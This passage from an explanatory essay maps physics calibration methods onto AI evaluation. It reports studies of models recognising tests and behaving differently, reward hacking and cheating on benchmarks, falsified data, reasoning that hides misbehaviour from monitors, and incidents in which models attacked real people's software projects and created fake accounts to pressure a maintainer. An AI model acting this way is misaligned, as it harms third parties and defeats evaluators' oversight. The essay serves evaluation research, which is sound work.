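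In the basic version of the method, the guarantee holds only if the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that a confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand, so a team that keeps labelling until the result looks good introduces a stopping bias. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most applications to AI also assume that earlier results don't influence the choice of cases to label, and it extends the method to rankings where they do influence it.

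### Language models as graders

A grader can be corrected the same way as the filter, by treating it as a detector of correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that answers half of its questions correctly gets a raw score of 60%, and the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

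They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so a model that wins half its comparisons might get an interval from 40% to 60%.

Correcting a grader may not be worth the labels it takes. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time before correction beats using the same labels for a direct human evaluation. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 Arena comparisons.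 Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried nine ways of reducing bias on five graders, and the best combination reached 71% agreement.

The two corrections also fail in different circumstances. Suppose people calibrate the grader above on a set where 75% of the answers are correct. It passes 0.9 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 75% of them, so the rectifier is zero. If the grader then scores a model that is right half the time, prediction-powered inference gives the raw 60%, while the confusion-matrix correction gives the true 50%. The confusion-matrix correction is safer if the proportion of correct answers changes, but risky if the grader errs at different rates on different models' answers.

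*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead with each of two graders.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Confusion matrix, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
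| Confusion matrix, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model well ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and its estimate was further from the truth than the raw scores. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by $J$, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a $J$ of 0.1 multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by ten. For the grader Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the confidence intervals were about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

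Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each graded model and the difference between the two values. In biology, that difference would have been a clear warning. On mathematics questions, the difference was compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Similarly, scale factors that agree within large uncertainties don't show that a tagger behaves the same way on two kinds of jet.

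A grader's accuracy can also change when the mix of cases changes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied graders that compare answers to questions about images and tend to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when these misleading cases made up 32% of the test, but only slightly better than chance when they made up half. For example, a grader that is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 15% of misleading ones would score 66% on the first mix and 52.5% on the second. The remedy, which physicists use for jets of different momentum, is to measure the error rate separately for each kind of case and then combine the rates in the proportions found in use.

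### Removing a spurious cue

Hospitals stain and scan tissue slides differently, and a network can learn to recognise the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that when classifiers built on large networks adapted for diagnosis named the wrong cancer type, the errors were linked to images of other cancers from the same hospital. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the ten networks. A later study of 20 networks standardised the slides' colours and adjusted the networks' internal representations, but performance still fell between hospitals.

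Decorrelating a classifier's output from the hospital that supplied the slide can remove information about the disease. Suppose two equally large hospitals send slides, and 80% of the patients at one have cancer but only 20% at the other. A classifier whose output is independent of the hospital must flag the same share of patients at both, so it misclassifies at least 30% of all patients. Physicists avoid this by requiring independence only for background events, which here would mean healthy patients.

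Many general methods lack this restriction. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), most existing methods generalised poorly on three benchmarks with spurious features, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes the classical methods' poor results to matching the overall distribution of inputs, which often aligns the spurious features instead of the relevant ones. One of these methods trains against an adversary. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compared specialised methods with ordinary training, using the same data, networks and tuning budget, and found that the specialised methods improved results very little.

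Matched data work better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which uses slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. It trains a network to give matching tissue similar representations whatever the stain or scanner. Because the disease is the same in each pair, this training can remove the scanner's effects from the representation while keeping information about the disease.

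The SPECTRA team measured robustness by looking at which images a network represents as similar. Let $A$ be the number of similar pairs that share a tissue class but come from different hospitals, and $B$ the number that share a hospital but differ in class. The robustness index is $A/(A+B)$, which is 1 when there are no pairs of the second kind. The index rose for all seven networks tested, in one case from 0.470 to 0.836. The team also used it to decide when to stop training, so the increase somewhat overstates the improvement. Better evidence comes from 38 separate slide-classification tasks, where the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the network.

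For four of the seven networks, the stated probabilities became less accurate on average. On one dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. That dataset comes from an archive in which each site code stands for one cancer type at one institution, so recognising the source helps a network identify the cancer. The experiments cannot show whether the networks lost only this shortcut or lost real biological information.

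The length of an answer is a harder cue to remove, because longer answers are sometimes better. Length matters most in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between score and length to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared, without making the trained language model worse.

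In another experiment, removing one bias made another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

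Jets don't adapt to a tagger, but a language model in training adapts to its reward model, so correcting the reward model changes the answers it will score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. Evaluators have to examine answers from the newly trained model and track other features of those answers, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods and found that too little was reported to establish that any of them had succeeded.

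### Reporting a range

A benchmark usually gives one score for performance under one set of conditions. Physicists would vary each condition within its known uncertainty and report the resulting range. The slides used for SPECTRA allow this test for image classifiers because they show the same tissue under 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity averages 90% over the seven scanners but is 84% on one of them. A hospital that owns that scanner should plan for 84%, and a buyer who hasn't chosen a scanner should see the whole range.

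The range should describe decisions at the threshold doctors will use. The SPECTRA paper cites a study of the same slides scanned on different machines, in which AUC barely changed but the predicted probabilities shifted. With a fixed threshold, the classifier would then flag different numbers of patients depending on the scanner, much as the same GN2 threshold keeps 70% of b-jets in one sample and 30% in another.

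Even 91 combinations may not cover the conditions at another hospital, because they all come from a single institution. An eighth scanner could lie outside the range of the first seven, just as a third generator can differ from the two that physicists used in training.

Physicists can shift jet energies by 2% because they have measured how accurately they know them, but no one can simulate next year's messages and say how large the simulation's errors are. The wording of harmful messages and people's views of what counts as harmful can also change. Bottom quarks decay in the same way every year, so physicists mainly have to keep track of the detector.

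People also disagree about labels, and this distorts measurements most when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are actually harmful, and a filter catches 90 of them. The labellers recognise all 100 but also mark 2% of the harmless messages, another 198, as harmful. The filter flags about 10 of those, so it appears to catch only about 100 of the 298 messages labelled harmful. Its measured sensitivity is 34% instead of 90%, and collecting more labels from the same people would not correct the error.

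## Applying these methods to AI systems that can recognise a test

A bottom quark decays in the same way whether or not physicists later assign the event to a control region. Scale factors, sidebands and the ABCD method all depend on this. A language model, however, may recognise from its input that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test no longer predicts its behaviour in use.

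Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction $a$ of its tasks as tests, its overall rate is

$$r = a\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose an AI system misbehaves on 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the evaluators' tests, they will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it mistakes 1% of real tasks for tests, its rate in use will be 1.98%, about ten times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the evaluators more certain of the 0.2% figure without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

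Test results can understate as well as overstate how well a model would behave in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

A model that can recognise a test is still a fixed function of its input, so the difference between tests and use is a kind of distribution shift. It is worse than a new scanner or tissue stain because the model's behaviour depends on the feature that separates tests from use.

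### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of this ability by Needham and colleagues. Leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

More recently, for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI collected transcripts of the model GPT-5.2 in real use, in several kinds of test, and in a "simulated deployment", where it wrote new replies to real past conversations. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether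 it behaves as its developers intend) or was considering how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting the grader | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
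| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The first column probably overstates what the model noticed while working, because the second copy saw the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. The second copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The other columns may understate what the model noticed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one. The share of SWE-Bench tasks in which recognition affected behaviour could therefore be almost any value.

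Training can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared early and late versions of a model from one training run. Awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes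 the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The model had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They returned to the moment before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another model invented the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each of nine levels,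 from no additions to 16. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at 86% to 100% for the first result and about 3% to 31% for the second.

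Evaluators can't use a model's answers about a situation to predict what it will do there. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question asked, since only three models clearly attacked under conditions in which they said the maintainer was real.

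Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an unrelated software project. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers can't say how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

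A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) still describes the behaviour as concerning. Astra correctly identified some flaws in the simulation but also asserted flaws that did not exist.

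Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model called the test a simulation.

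### Removing the cues

Making a tagger independent of mass corresponds to making a model's behaviour independent of whether it is being tested. The most direct way to do this is to remove whatever distinguishes tests from real use.

Making a test realistic is hardest when the model uses software tools, because the tools have to respond realistically too. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools on about 120,000 internal coding tasks. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is chance. This is a two-sample test, with the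 usual weakness that a different model might detect a difference the judge missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test in which the judge chose the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The difference may be due to cues that remained in the simulated tasks, but Astra may also mention tests more often than the mixture of models that produced the original traffic.

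Researchers can also change a model's internal values and observe the effect on its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe, a weighted sum of these values, distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Researchers could subtract the pattern such a probe finds from the internal values as the model runs, and check whether the model misbehaves more often. An increase would suggest that its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. But any such change can also damage the model, so they would need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting random patterns of the same size.

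If behaviour didn't change, that would be weaker evidence. The network might hold the same information elsewhere, just as a jet's other properties can reveal its mass. The probe may also have learned something other than test awareness, such as the format of test questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether apparent awareness is only a response to that format. A probe that separates multiple-choice questions from casual chat would look successful even if the model couldn't recognise a test.

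A simpler option is to set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. Across all the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. So expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would make this check useless without necessarily changing how the model behaves during tests.

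### Calibrating on real conversations

The closest equivalent to measuring a tagger on real jets is to test a new model on what people actually ask. For their simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the fraction of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. After release, they applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

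The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was no lower. They did better in the 11 categories where the rate really changed, coming closer in 8 of them.

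The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of the largest errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. This should have reproduced the real rates if the environment was perfectly realistic. The rates differed, and the researchers found that the artificial environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

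Physicists would turn such a comparison into a scale factor. Suppose a released model misbehaves 5 times per 100,000 replies in the artificial environment and 15 times per 100,000 in real use. The scale factor is 3, so if the artificial environment gives a forecast of 4 per 100,000 for the next model, the corrected forecast is 12. This assumes that the next model responds to the artificial environment as the old one did, which is doubtful if it is better at recognising tests. On the same simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%.

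The monitor that flags misbehaviour also has an efficiency, which may differ between models. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of nearly four standard errors if the counts are independent. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 38% instead of 53%. To correct for this, evaluators would need to measure the monitor's efficiency separately for each model, using cases where they already know that the model misbehaved.

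Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023–2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

### Hidden tests and fixed criteria

Besides blinding the analysts, AI evaluators need to keep test questions from developers, who might train on them, and keep the model from recognising the test. Keeping the questions private helps prevent training on them, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from recognising the test. OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench are both private, yet GPT-5.2 identified about 99% of their transcripts as tests.

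A model can also learn to recognise a secret test by training on similar ones. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial situations much like those in its training. During the later stages of training, the share of these tests in which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 20% to 80%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing new kinds of test after training ends.

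Some tests contain a trap that works only if the model doesn't notice it. OpenAI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. Astra never attacked the target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in most runs. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and probably easy to recognise, since Astra considered how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model can suspect that a task is deliberately impossible without noticing the trap, so the objection weakens the result without refuting it.

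Evaluators also need to decide how they will count results before they see them, because otherwise they can easily choose a rule that favours one model. METR (2026), which measures how long a software task AI models can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For example, a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest scores 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if evaluators drop those tasks, and 80% if they count them as successes.

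Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. One was that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change, and they reported that it failed. They also fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but this was only partial blinding because they had updated the forecasting method after the model's release.

### Failures too rare to see

A serious failure may be so rare that no test reveals it. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that evaluators can't exclude with 95% confidence:

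$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Evaluators would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10 million.

The tests also have to be independent. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's exercises, which suggests an upper bound of 1% on the rate at which it would do so. But the 300 runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent tests and the bound would be 3%.

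Even a valid bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which bounds the rate at 0.015%. Changing the instructions reduced the rate by roughly a factor of ten or more. Evaluators who had tested only the second version would have had a bound far below the true rate for the first. Apollo also found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did, and does not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

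Evaluators can find rare failures more efficiently by testing risky cases more often, then correcting for the oversampling when they estimate the overall failure rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails in 1% of those. The overall rate is one in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 conversations from ordinary use would probably contain no failures. If evaluators instead run 5,000 tests on risky conversations, they can expect about 50 failures. Multiplying the measured 1% failure rate by the 0.1% share of conversations that are risky gives an overall rate of 1.0 ± 0.14 failures per 100,000.

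This small error bar covers only the risky type of conversation. If the evaluators run another 5,000 tests on ordinary conversations and find no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.06%, or 60 per 100,000. The precise answer therefore depends on assuming that the remaining conversations are safe.

Researchers can also extrapolate from failures that are unlikely but measurable. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write, so they can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces that reply one time in a million, the riskiest of 1,000 produces it one time in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 produces it one time in 10,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will produce it one time in 100.

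Unlike the simple bound, this can warn of failures that no one has seen. But like a sideband fit, it assumes that a smooth trend continues outside the measured range. A failure that occurs only when the model is sure it isn't in a test could be missing from the trend entirely. The calculation is also much harder when harm results from a long series of actions instead of a single reply.

### Reruns, monitoring and their limits

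Physicists can't repeat a collision with a single detail changed, but AI evaluators can rerun a model from any point in a task and change one detail. In an early version of its hacking exercises, AISI found malicious actions by Astra in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The researchers had changed only the instructions, so they could attribute the drop to that change.

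Evaluators can also keep measuring a model after its release. Unlike physicists searching for a hypothetical particle, an AI company can sample the cases it cares about, which are the tasks people give its model. OpenAI, for example, monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. A failure rate measured this way doesn't depend on a test resembling real use, but it does depend on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. The misbehaviour may also have harmed people by the time the company measures it.

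A strategic model would be much harder to assess. UK AISI warned in 2025 that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might miss. Sampling real use wouldn't necessarily help. If a good opportunity for sabotage arises once in 10 million tasks, a clean record over a million tasks is almost no evidence of what the model would do when that opportunity came.

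Companies also replace models often, and a measurement of one version may not apply to the next. Attempted attacks fell by a large amount from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and they could rise by as much in a later version. Each version therefore needs new measurements, including of how often it recognises tests.

Open-ended tasks are the hardest to sample. The simulated deployments replace only the model's next turn, so they may miss problems that build up over many exchanges with a user. Past conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools that earlier models never had. Williams and colleagues warn that even sampling risky cases more heavily would not be enough if a new model can fail in ways that the old conversations don't trigger.
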